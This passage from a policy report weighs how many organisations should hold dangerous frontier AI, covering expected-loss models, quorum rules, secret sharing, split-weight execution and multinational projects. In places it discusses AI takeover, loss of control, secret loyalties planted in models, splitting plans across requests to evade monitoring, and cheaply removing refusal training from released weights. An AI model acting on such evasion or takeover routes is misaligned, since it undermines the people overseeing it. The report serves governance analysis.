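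Common causes of misuse, by contrast, make it less likely that any incident happens at all. The effect of similarity among holders therefore depends on what they have in common. The case against having many holders may weaken if they share reasons to cause harm, but the case for having many fails if the same things prevent them all from stopping it.

Holders also differ from one another. In the second column, adding a second company raises the expected loss from 6.0% to 6.9%. Adding an inspectorate instead lowers the expected loss to 3.6%, if the inspectorate has the same 50% chance of stopping the company but only a 0.1% chance of misusing the capability and a 0.1% chance of attempting a power grab.

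The inputs may also change as the number of holders grows, because competition can make developers less careful. Even a small effect can change the best number. If each rival adds 0.1 percentage points to every holder's chance of misuse, the best number in the first column falls from six to one, with four a close second.

Vetting can also get worse as numbers grow. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates Sagan's argument about guards at a dangerous site. Managers hire more guards whenever security looks too low, but their capacity to supervise them stays the same, so infiltrators get in more easily as the force grows. Security rises at first, then falls before it reaches the target, and the managers keep hiring until they reach their budget limit. A programme that gave many more organisations access to a model without hiring more people to check them could fail in the same way.

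Adding holders can also make each one more useful. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied to Sagan that guards at some American nuclear plants expected to be outgunned and said they would probably run from an attack. A larger force might stay and fight. Similarly, a company that wouldn't defy a president alone might do so if four others had already refused. In that case, $b$ rises with the number of holders, and the formula underestimates the value of having several.

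Bunn also showed that the best number of guards depends heavily on how each additional guard is assumed to reduce the others' effectiveness. In one of Sagan's examples, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points because people leave the work to others. Two guards are best, and six are useless. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each additional guard. Five guards are then best, and protection declines only slowly beyond that. With a multiplier of 0.95, protection rises to nearly 100% and stays there for any force of a realistic size. Bunn pointed out that no public data showed which curve was right, and thought it probably differed from site to site.

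Bunn's remedy was to collect data from mock attacks. American nuclear sites already held exercises in which attackers and guards used weapons similar to those in laser tag, and Bunn suggested using these exercises to compare guard forces of different sizes. AI developers could similarly study misuse by paying testers to pose as corrupt employees of an approved organisation and recording how far they get, which would give at least a rough idea of $m$. It's much harder to imagine an exercise that would measure $b$, because participants would know that no government was really going to fall.

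$b$ probably depends more on law and politics than on the number of holders. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that the consequences depend on factors such as accountability, institutional constraints and whether people can contest decisions. Five companies that courts can protect from the executive may be a stronger check than fifteen without that protection.

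### Published attempts at a number

Researchers have looked for best numbers in related fields, with conflicting results. Rulers who fear a coup sometimes divide their armed forces into rival organisations. Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, examined data for 1975 to 1999 and found that the risk of a coup attempt was lowest when a country had about two equally strong military organisations, and higher with fewer or more.

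That is nearly the opposite of the table above, in which two is often a bad number. This may be because a single army already contains many officers who might plot, so splitting it in two creates a rival without adding many new plotters. A second AI company, by contrast, adds a new set of executives who might plot.

The evidence for this finding is also mixed. Böhmelt and Pilster found good support for their claim about coup attempts but not for the same claim about coup success, which is closer to what $b$ measures. *Coup-Proofing* describes the evidence on rival forces as inconsistent and cites a 2012 study by Powell that found no significant relationship between such forces and either coup attempts or their outcomes.

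Research on rival states has the same problem. Wagner's *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* models an international system as a game and finds that systems of two to five states can all be stable, but that three is the most stable number in one well-defined sense. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* draws almost the opposite conclusion from three historical systems with three great powers, including China's Three Kingdoms in the third century. It argues that such systems are more warlike than those with two powers or many. The two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest, and when any of the three suddenly declines, the other two race to prey on it.

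Both could be right, because a system in which no state can eliminate the others may still have many wars. For AI, an alliance of weaker holders against the strongest might prevent a power grab. But three ancient or medieval cases can't show how AI companies would behave, and companies can merge, hire one another's staff or appeal to a government.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* comes closest to giving a number for a future with advanced AI. It estimates that roughly 10,000 to a million people with different values should share control of the long-term future, assuming that these powerholders differ from one another as much as two randomly chosen living people do.

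Part of the argument concerns the rare people who are highly motivated to pursue the right values, whom Forethought calls "bodhisattvas". Most other powerholders are "easygoers", who care little about distant parts of space, so a few bodhisattvas could buy the resources there cheaply. "Rivals" want the same resources for incompatible purposes. If there are $B$ bodhisattvas and $R$ rivals with equal wealth, the future achieves a share $B/(B+R)$ of its possible value.

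Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. With 100 powerholders, there is probably no one of either kind, and the bodhisattvas' expected share is about 1%. That share rises to 9% with 1,000 powerholders and 43% with 10,000, then levels off at 50%. Forethought is very unsure how common bodhisattvas are, with guesses ranging from one person in four to one in a million, so it expects diminishing gains up to about a million powerholders.

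Having more powerholders also helps people pay for things that everyone values a little. Someone who values a shared good a thousandth as much as a private goal gains from a joint deal only if at least a thousand people contribute equally. Other powerholders could also improve people's thinking, because a lone dictator may hear only from flatterers. Forethought expects most of that benefit to come from the first ten to a hundred powerholders, with some further gains up to about 10,000 from people who champion rare but important ideas.

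The best number falls when Forethought adds "destroyers", any one of whom would ruin everything. It guesses that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer. In the bodhisattva model, adding powerholders then helps until there are about 10,000. Beyond that it does harm, because there is probably already a bodhisattva and each new powerholder might be a destroyer. The formula for AI holders has the same trade-off, since the benefit of adding another holder shrinks while the danger from each one remains.

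Even so, the 10,000 refers to powerholders, meaning people with a share in deciding the future, not to how many organisations should be able to run a dangerous model. A powerholder could be a voter who has never used a frontier model. A country with three AI companies under firm democratic control could have millions of powerholders but only three holders. Under a dictator, 10,000 obedient officials could all be holders while only one person had power. Forethought also thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could destroy so much alone, but that possibility is the main worry with a dangerous biological capability.

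Forethought says that its results depend heavily on guesses, and that the best number is probably higher than it calculated, because its models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of person who tends to seize it. Its more useful conclusion may be that the first increases in the number of powerholders matter most. Going from one powerholder to a hundred brings most of the benefit of disagreement, so preventing a coup by a tiny group is worth more than a similar effort to reduce milder inequality.

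Other work on the subject doesn't give a number. Forethought compared one Western AI project with several and doubted that the dangers of AI takeover and proliferation outweigh the danger of concentrated power, but added that "we haven't modeled it out". Estimates by nonplus of how likely a tiny group is to control the future don't help either, because they don't include how that chance would change with another holder.

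### The case for zero

If $n$ is zero, nobody can misuse the capability or seize power with it, so the formula gives a loss of zero. That makes zero the best number in every column of the table. The result is trivial because the formula counts only harms, but it shows that anyone choosing a number also has to consider what people would lose if nobody held the capability and whether anyone could enforce a ban.

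In the first column, the expected loss with six holders is 3.9% of the loss from a serious misuse. If the benefits of the capability are worth less than that, nobody should hold it. It can have real benefits, such as helping maintainers repair software. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking the anniversary of a book that argues superhuman AI would kill everyone, describes Project Glasswing as an attempt to forestall a cybersecurity crisis. With no holders, the maintainers would have had no such help, but they would have needed much less of it if attackers and every other developer had also been banned from holding the capability.

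Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, make the fullest case for zero holders. (This is Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, not the Barnett who distinguished three kinds of concentration.) They want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. Governments would then use it to halt frontier AI development, perhaps for decades, until researchers knew how to make such systems safe. Barnett and Scher accept that there wasn't enough political will for a halt in 2025, so for now they ask governments to preserve the option.

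They compare this plan with three others. The ratings in the table are theirs, but the column on who holds the most dangerous AI is this report's rough interpretation.

| Plan | Who holds the most dangerous AI | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Nobody | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | One government project | High | Low | High | High |
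| Light regulation of companies | Several companies, and eventually many others | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rival states threaten to sabotage each other's AI | A few states, which hold back | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Lock-in here means that the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship. Barnett and Scher's ratings show the familiar trade-off: moving from one national project to many companies raises the risk of misuse from low to high and lowers the risk of lock-in from high to medium. But they rate the risk of losing control of the AI as high in both cases. If they are right, choosing between one holder and nine does not address the greatest danger, because none of them could control the system.

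People who want a halt and people who want to choose the right number of holders disagree mainly about $m$. Barnett and Scher think that AI far more capable than humans would by default escape human control and probably cause extinction, which would put $m$ nearer 50% than 1%. If $m$ is 50% and $H$ is 1, a ban is better than any number of permitted holders even if it will probably fail, provided that failure leaves only one secret holder. For a model that finds software flaws and can't escape control, $m$ is far lower, and a halt is much harder to justify.

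At lower values of $m$, whether a ban is the better choice depends heavily on the chance that it fails. Suppose a ban leaves either nobody or one secret holder. With the inputs that make nine holders best, the expected loss is 51.0% with a secret monopolist and 10.4% with nine known holders. A ban is then worse than permitting nine holders if the chance of a secret one is above about 20%, even before counting the benefits that everyone else gives up. With the inputs that make six best, the threshold is about 71%.

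Barnett and Scher would enforce a halt mainly through the specialised chips that AI needs, because large numbers of chips are detectable and easy to count, and a few companies dominate the supply chain. But they note that the number of chips needed for a dangerous system is falling, that countries may learn to make their own, and that some chips may sit in military sites that no government wants inspectors to visit. A halt in the United States alone could buy time to negotiate with other countries, but only if American companies were well ahead, and a lead of about three months over China leaves little time to agree on a treaty.

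Barnett and Scher mention the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as precedents. They concede that the technologies restricted in this way often offered only modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will be extremely useful before the point at which they think it has to stop. The convention is also a discouraging example because, if Alibekov's account of the Soviet smallpox programme is true, a leading member broke it on an enormous scale.

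A halt wouldn't remove the danger of concentrated power either, because whoever decides what counts as dangerous AI and enforces that decision could abuse the position. This is presumably why Barnett and Scher rate a halt's risk of lock-in as medium. They propose a treaty that several countries enforce together and that places the same obligations on all of them, which they regard as safer than a halt that one country imposes after winning the race.

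Their most persuasive point is that a halt becomes harder to coordinate over time, as each additional organisation gains the ability to develop frontier AI. One of their open questions is how far AI could spread before an Off Switch stopped being feasible. A halt that began in December 2026 could prevent new models, but it couldn't recall the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people had already downloaded. So even people who doubt that a halt will ever be necessary have some reason to keep it possible.

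### Which mistakes can people undo?

A developer that gives five organisations a model's weights can give them to fifty more next year, but it can't then go back to five. Since nobody knows the best number, this is a good argument for starting with few holders. The argument is weaker for hosted access, which is much easier to withdraw.

A developer that starts with few holders to learn how risky they are will learn slowly, because a short period of good behaviour provides very little evidence about rare disasters. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that each holder's chance of serious misuse is 0.1% a year or 1% a year. It admits ten holders, and a year passes without serious misuse. That would happen 99% of the time at the lower risk and 90% of the time at the higher one, so the developer should be about 52% confident in the lower figure. It would need around 25 years without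 serious misuse to reach odds of ten to one in favour of the lower figure. Near misses, such as blocked attempts and stolen passwords, happen more often, so the developer would learn faster from them if the holders reported them.

A developer rarely has 25 years, because rivals can match a new capability within months. Starting with few holders usually helps much more by giving defenders time than by helping anyone find the right number.

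Having too few holders can also be a permanent mistake. If AI research accelerated and one project gained the huge lead that Forethought warns of, its leaders might seize power. They would then have no reason to admit a second holder, and nobody else could make them. A plan to begin with one holder and add others later assumes that the first holder will still be willing to share access, or that someone will be able to force it to.

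Restricted access can contribute to this danger well before AI reaches that level. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that a model like Mythos makes some coups more plausible, because it could let a smaller group with less expertise carry out coordinated attacks on important digital infrastructure. Project Glasswing gave privileged access to companies that run much of that infrastructure. This is sensible for defence, but it also means the first members of such a programme need watching.

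Which mistake is more likely to be permanent depends on how closely matched the developers are. As long as several of them can produce similar models within months, restricting one model to fifty organisations can't create a lasting monopoly. Publishing its weights is still irreversible, so caution about weights is the better policy. If one company's internal-only models began to pull far ahead, the greater danger would be waiting too long to give anyone else access. The company would be a poor judge of when to share them because it would have an interest in delay.

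A developer that starts with a few holders and adds more later may also pass through numbers that are worse than either the first or the last. In the example with weak holders, a developer that went from one holder to sixty by admitting similar organisations one at a time would pass through ten, where the expected loss is more than three times as high as with one. It could avoid most of this increase by first admitting holders, such as the inspectorate, that are unlikely to seize power and able to stop others from doing so.

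## Can access be shared without letting each holder act alone?

The calculations so far have assumed that each holder of frontier AI access can act alone, so every new holder adds a risk of misuse, just as giving a second manager the key to a bank vault doubles the number of people who could rob it. If the vault has two locks and each manager can open only one, adding the second manager makes a robbery harder. Several designs would similarly make holders of AI access depend on one another.

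### How many holders should have to agree?

A quorum rule requires at least $k$ of $n$ holders to consent to an action. Provided that something physically stops a holder from acting without that consent, the rule can restrain even people who would ignore the result of the votes that Bostrom and colleagues recommend against the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose each of five independent holders has a 5% chance of wanting to take a harmful step. If any one of them can take it, the chance that it happens is $1-0.95^5$, or 22.6%. If three have to agree, the chance is

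$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}(0.05)^j(0.95)^{5-j} \approx 0.12\%,$$

which adds up the chances that exactly three, four or five of them want it.

Quorums also block good actions. The last column of the table assumes that each holder wrongly refuses a good action 10% of the time.

| Holders who must agree, out of five | Chance that a harmful action goes ahead | Chance that a good action is blocked |
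|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) analyses this trade-off for organisations, includes the cost of having more people evaluate each proposal, and works out the best level of consensus. In the example here, if good and harmful proposals are equally common, requiring four holders to agree instead of three is worthwhile only if a harmful action is at least 65 times as bad as losing a good one. For requiring five instead of four, the threshold is about 11,000 times. Requiring unanimity may be right for publishing the weights of a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but it would be far too strict for scanning a hospital's network for flaws.

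A quorum also allows more holders without more misuse, provided the threshold rises with their number. If five of nine holders must agree, the harmful action goes ahead 0.003% of the time and the good one fails 0.09% of the time, both less often than with three of five. If only three of nine had to agree, the harmful action would go ahead 0.8% of the time.

These figures assume that the holders decide independently. If there is a 1% chance that a head of government can make every holder agree, no quorum can bring the risk below 1%.

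Another drawback of quorums, which matters more for power grabs, is that a holder can't use the model alone to resist the others. If three of the five holders plot together, they can use the model and the two honest ones can't. Five companies with separate models would be more dangerous in ordinary times, but two of them could still oppose the other three. Quorums therefore work better for steps that nobody should take alone, such as publishing weights or designing weapons, than for defence.

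### Two keys, or one key in pieces

American crews who operate Minuteman nuclear missiles work under a two-person rule. Each officer has a launch key, and the slots are too far apart for one person to turn both at once. A crew in another control centre must also turn its keys. This makes it very hard for a rogue officer to launch a missile, but it doesn't restrain the president, who can order a launch alone. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

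Forethought recommends similar rules inside AI companies, including for their most senior executives. Several people would have to approve any use of a model without guardrails, and several would review all the code used in development. The company would also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so anyone could later check whether the weights had changed. For armies, Forethought suggests that large groups of autonomous weapons should need orders from several people, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective.

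Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Tom Davidson for the 80,000 Hours podcast, objected that leaders considering a power grab would undermine such controls from the start. Davidson replied that most of them probably wouldn't be planning one at that stage. They would be taking whatever next step increased their influence, and a rule against misuse by staff would seem reasonable to them. Exempting senior people would look odd, and removing the rule later would attract attention.

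That is a good argument for adopting the rules early, while a company still has thousands of employees who would notice their removal. But an organisation can drop a two-person rule openly and for decent reasons. After a co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed a Germanwings airliner in 2015, many airlines began requiring two people in the cockpit at all times. German airlines had dropped the requirement by 2017, after safety reviews concluded that it didn't make flights safer and could bring new risks. An executive who wanted to remove a rule could offer similar reasons, whether or not they were true.

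Mathematics can enforce a quorum more strictly than office rules can. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks, every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

Shamir's solution uses curves. Suppose any two people in a group should be able to recover the number 7. Draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as $y = 7 + 3x$, and give each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16) and so on. Two people can draw the line and read off the 7. One person can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. To require three people, use a parabola. In general, to hide a secret $D$ so that any $k$ people can recover it, choose random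 numbers $a_1$ to $a_{k-1}$ and give person $i$ the value $q(i)$, where

$$q(x) = D + a_1x + a_2x^2 + \dots + a_{k-1}x^{k-1}.$$

Shamir does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number, which ensures that $k-1$ pieces reveal nothing about the secret. With five pieces and a threshold of three, the owners can lose two pieces and still recover the secret, and a thief who steals two learns nothing. The owners can also issue new pieces for the same secret from time to time, so that a thief can't collect enough of them over the years.

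The owners of a frontier model could encrypt its weights and split the key in this way, but that offers less protection once the model is in use. Shamir gives the example of a company whose cheques need three executives' signatures. When three executives insert their cards, the signing machine assembles a temporary copy of the key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy. Signing a cheque takes a moment, but a frontier model may run day and night on many machines, all of which need the decrypted weights. Anyone who controls those machines may be able to copy the full weights, and would then no longer need the key or anyone else's consent to use the model.

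### Running a model that nobody holds in full

One way to keep any holder from acting alone is never to assemble the model's weights where a single party controls them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes several ways to do this. Each party could hold a different part of the model and run only that part. Cryptography could let the parties compute an answer together without showing one another their parts, though this is very slow for large models. Or the model could run inside secure hardware that releases an answer only if every party has agreed, though this was still hypothetical in 2024.

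A small version of the idea has worked. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports a trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software. The institute wanted to test an Anthropic model with biology questions it couldn't reveal, and Anthropic didn't want to reveal the model's weights. OpenMined put both in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents even from the people running the machine. Each side could approve or refuse every computation, and the test took under two hours after setup. Using this method with the largest models would need further work. Five rivals who have to share a model every day would also be much harder to satisfy than two parties who want the same test to succeed.

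*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that parties might shut down their parts so often that the system becomes useless. A model split among five parties with no spare copies can run only when all five take part. If each party is independently offline or refusing 2% of the time, the model is unavailable almost 10% of the time. Spare copies of the parts would help, but they would also let a smaller group run the model.

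A developer might instead lock some capabilities inside weights that it publishes. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes a single published file with different levels of access, where a secret rearrangement of the weights unlocks more of the model. If this worked reliably, people could have the whole file without being able to use all of the model's capabilities. But someone with the file could try to train the missing capabilities back in, with nobody watching and no limit on attempts. The developer also couldn't take the secret back from anyone who had learned it.

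For now, then, a quorum is credible mainly while the weights stay on machines that no single party controls, or that outsiders can inspect.

### Choosing recipients one capability at a time

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson says developers should decide separately for each capability who needs it to keep others in check. He thinks they don't have to choose between giving access to a few insiders and giving it to the whole public. His proposal needs no new cryptography. The table combines his suggestions with Forethought's advice on AI research and weapons.

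| Capability | Who would have access |
|---|---|
| Political and military strategy | For example, 100 of the developer's employees, 100 members of each party in Congress, and people in the executive, the intelligence services and the courts |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | The military for defence, several teams at the developer, other parts of government and a few key organisations |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
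| Designing weapons | Nobody, except under a government contract that several public bodies oversee |
| Biological weapons | Nobody |

The first row is the most unusual. Davidson worries that a political faction with much better strategic advice than its opponents could outmanoeuvre them and gradually remove the limits on its power. Wiblin added that Congress and the courts have the legal authority to act on what they learn, and are still powerful enough to insist on access. The 2026 access programmes, by contrast, chose recipients mostly for their ability to repair important software. Anyone can already get strategic advice from a public model, so the first row matters most for models that are only used internally.

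However, capabilities are hard to separate. The model that drafts a legislative strategy can also write an exploit, and only refusals and filters keep a senator's assistant from getting one. The list of recipients is also long. If it had 400 people and each independently had a 0.5% chance a year of letting an outsider in, there would be an 87% chance each year that at least one did.

Davidson doesn't expect a single misuse to let a small group take over the United States, so he thinks the defences only need to stay mostly ahead. The developer can also close a leaking account, because it still hosts the model. This argument is reasonable for strategic advice but weaker for cyber capabilities because, as Davidson points out, one serious attack could disable the monitoring that everything else depends on.

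The last row, in which nobody is supposed to have a capability, has a different weakness. Forethought warns that the guardrails must then be impossible to get around, because otherwise a single actor might end up with the capability alone. Somebody also has to test what the model can do, and Davidson would let testers use a version without refusals, so in practice a few closely watched people would have the capability. This restriction still seems right for biological weapons, given how hard they are to defend against.

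Who picks the hundred members of each party also matters. If the party's leader chooses them and can remove them at will, they amount to one independent holder, even though all hundred have access.

### Can customers check their supplier?

Nearly everyone on Davidson's list would use the model on the developer's servers. This access is enough for some kinds of checking. Employees could ask the model how someone might plant a secret loyalty in the next model, then guard against it. A legislative committee could ask how a president might abuse a proposed emergency law. Such work is useful before a crisis, while the service is still running.

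The committee's access is much less useful in a direct conflict with the supplier. If the supplier hosts the model, it could read the committee's questions and learn what the committee suspects. It could also quietly provide a weaker version, or one with a secret loyalty that leads it to conceal the evidence. The supplier, a cloud company or a government could also cut off the committee's access.

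If a chief executive is the threat, a court or ministry might force the company to keep the service running. If a head of government is the threat, the committee depends on the company defying him. If the two are working together, the committee will probably lose access when it needs it most.

Contracts could make this harder. Forethought recommends agreements that let companies and governments veto each other's most dangerous projects. A contract might also require a court's consent before anyone cuts off a legislature's access. The supplier could break such a contract, but a committee that lost access when an emergency was declared would at least know something was wrong. That warning would be useful only if the committee could get access or help elsewhere.

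Davidson thinks that even a second developer would provide an independent check on secret loyalties and on misuse by insiders. He suggests that a single project might get some of the same benefit by having separate teams train their systems independently. But the teams would still answer to the same director, who could presumably merge or dismiss them.

Monitoring creates a further problem when the users are politicians. A plotter can split a plan into many harmless-looking requests, so Davidson relays his colleague Lukas Finnveden's suggestion that an AI system search for patterns across many conversations, possibly by many people. Whoever received the results would know what every opposition politician was working on. Neither the company nor the White House should therefore review Congress's conversations, and probably no single body should.

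To resist a plot, somebody must have weights and chips beyond the plotters' reach, and other countries are the obvious candidates.

### A project run by several democracies

If several countries ever built a frontier model together, Davidson would want several members each to store a full copy of the weights, so that the United States couldn't seize them and cut off the rest. Each of those members could then resist a seizure alone, but could also misuse the model alone or lose it to a thief. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, would give each member only part of the weights. No country could then resist a seizure or misuse the model by itself, and a thief couldn't get the whole model from one country.

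MacAskill's plan, set out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran early communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. Countries that stayed out but agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap access and a share of the profits.

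The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Any four founders could therefore block a major decision, even though the eight founders other than the United States would together have only 15% of the votes. The second condition matters because the United States might reach two-thirds of the votes alone. Companies could buy shares but not vote, and if they bought the whole 23% on offer and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, just over two-thirds.

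If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights so that decrypting them required six of the nine founding countries. If each country held one equal piece, six of them could decrypt the weights without the United States. Shamir's method could prevent this by giving more pieces to more important members.

In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill argued that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during the transition to advanced AI, but that five are unlikely to all do so. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of all five becoming authoritarian would be 1 in 100,000. The risks would not be independent, because the same technology and frightened voters could affect all five countries. But even if a shared cause had a 2% chance of bringing down all five, that risk would be about a fifth of the risk for one country.

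MacAskill also thinks the members would restrain one another before any of them failed. When they agreed on rules for the AI's behaviour, each would want to forbid it from helping anyone, including the American president, overthrow a democracy.

Wiblin objected to MacAskill that a project led by the United States that first gets rid of its competitors looks like a perfect setting for a power grab. MacAskill agreed that this was the main worry. He replied that a world willing to create such a project would probably otherwise have a purely American one, which would be worse. He doesn't claim that the shared project would clearly be better than well-regulated private companies, and he lists abuse of concentrated power among its disadvantages.

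The comparison with an American project is persuasive, but all five countries failing isn't the only risk that matters. Half of the project's computers would be in the United States, and they would need usable weights to run the model. If the United States turned authoritarian, its government could send soldiers to those data centres. MacAskill's plan gives the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for this situation. If any founder could use one alone, and each had a 5% chance a year of doing so by mistake or in a quarrel, the chance of at least one needless shutdown in a given year would be 37%. Requiring two founders to agree would lower that to about 7%, and would still let the other founders stop a seizure if they acted before American soldiers had disabled the switches.

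### Promising not to use an advantage

One country may get far ahead in AI without sharing anything. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States, in that position, could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use its AI to destroy them as independent states. Rivals who weren't convinced might start a war to stop the United States from getting that far ahead.

A promise is credible only if whoever makes it would lose more than they gained by breaking it. A government with overwhelming power would gain a great deal by breaking its promise and might no longer care about its reputation. Spending money to show good faith doesn't help either, because an aggressive government would also spend it to avoid a war until it was ready to attack. Leaders and their aims can also change, so even a sincere promise may not last.

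Patell and Guest suggest measures the United States could begin now, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules AI systems learn to follow. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, including one by machines. It could also tighten the law on covert action, which in some circumstances lets a president inform only eight members of Congress.

Their more speculative measures would give outsiders some physical control. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. A sufficiently powerful United States might take the chips back. But if the host could destroy them at the first sign of an attack, the United States would have to strike the host at the same time as its main target. Patell and Guest also consider weapons that fire only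 in self-defence. It is fairly easy to build a weapon that detects whether it has entered a forbidden country, but much harder to build one that can't be fooled about who attacked first.

All of these measures are difficult to verify. Rivals would have to believe that the AI systems they knew about obeyed the rules and that there were no secret ones. Anyone with the weights can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests for little money, so an inspection proves little about how the model will behave a month later.

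Patell and Guest reply that restraint doesn't have to be completely convincing, because rivals will be unsure whether an overwhelming advantage is possible at all. Suppose a rival would start a preventive war if it saw more than a 25% chance of destruction, and that a set of measures lowers its estimate that the United States would abuse such an advantage from 60% to 35%. If the rival is certain that the advantage is coming, 35% is still too high. If it sees only a 64% chance of that, the measures lower its overall estimate from 38% to 22%, and it doesn't attack.

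A promise to foreign governments doesn't protect people at home, though, because a weapon that can't enter China could still fire on a crowd in Washington. Forethought tentatively suggests the opposite limit, that fully autonomous weapons could never fire on a country's own citizens. The measures that involve Congress are the most useful, because a president who has to tell more legislators about secret weapons will find it harder to use them against foreign countries or people at home.
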